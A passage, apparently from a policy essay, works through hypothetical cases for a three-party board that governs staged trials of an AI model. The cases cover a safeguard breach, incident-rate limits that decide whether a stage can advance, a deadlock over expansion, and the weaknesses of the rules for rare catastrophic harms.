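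Suppose that halfway through stage 1, an attacker gets around a safeguard and breaks into a company's computers. C, acting alone, pauses the trial. A repairs the safeguard within the 14 days, and A and C vote to resume. At the end of the term, one incident in 4,000 uses puts the upper limit on the incident rate at 11.9 per 10,000 uses, so the board cannot move to stage 2 and renews stage 1 instead. If the next 4,000 uses bring no incident, the limit falls to 5.9 and stage 2 becomes possible. A stricter board would count only the uses since the repair, because the earlier ones tested a different safeguard.

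A deadlock could arise after a successful stage 2. A and B want to move to stage 3, but C votes no because it fears that attackers will find it easier to hide among 1,000 firms. The proposal lapses after 30 days, and stage 2 continues. When its term ends, C offers to renew only if A halves the number of firms, and A refuses. The trial then runs at stage 1 for a month while the 100 firms leave, and ends. A and B each lose $2 million per term, and C loses its own use of the model. No outside body decides for them, so all three have a reason to settle before the term ends. C has the stronger position because it loses less. It can't ask for money because the price is fixed, but it can ask for other concessions.

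These rules would sometimes stop a trial that was worth continuing. At 12 incidents per 10,000 uses, each use would bring A and B $800 and cost C $600, but the board could not move to the next stage. The rules also assume that every incident costs about the same. After one term at each stage, A would have paid $45.6 million, far too little to cover a disaster costing billions. The 14,000 uses in the first two stages would also be unlikely to reveal such a rare event.
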